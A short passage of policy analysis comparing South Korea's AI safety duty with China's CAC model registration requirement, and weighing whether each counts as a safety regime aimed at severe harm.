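For classification purposes, South Korea's duty is therefore more of a safety regime than China's registration requirement, because it is aimed at severe harm. But it is weak, and China's requirement gives regulators more power to stop a model. The classification would change if the CAC added a serious test for severe harm to registration. Chinese officials have been able to do this since 2023 and have not, which counts against treating registration as a future safety regime.
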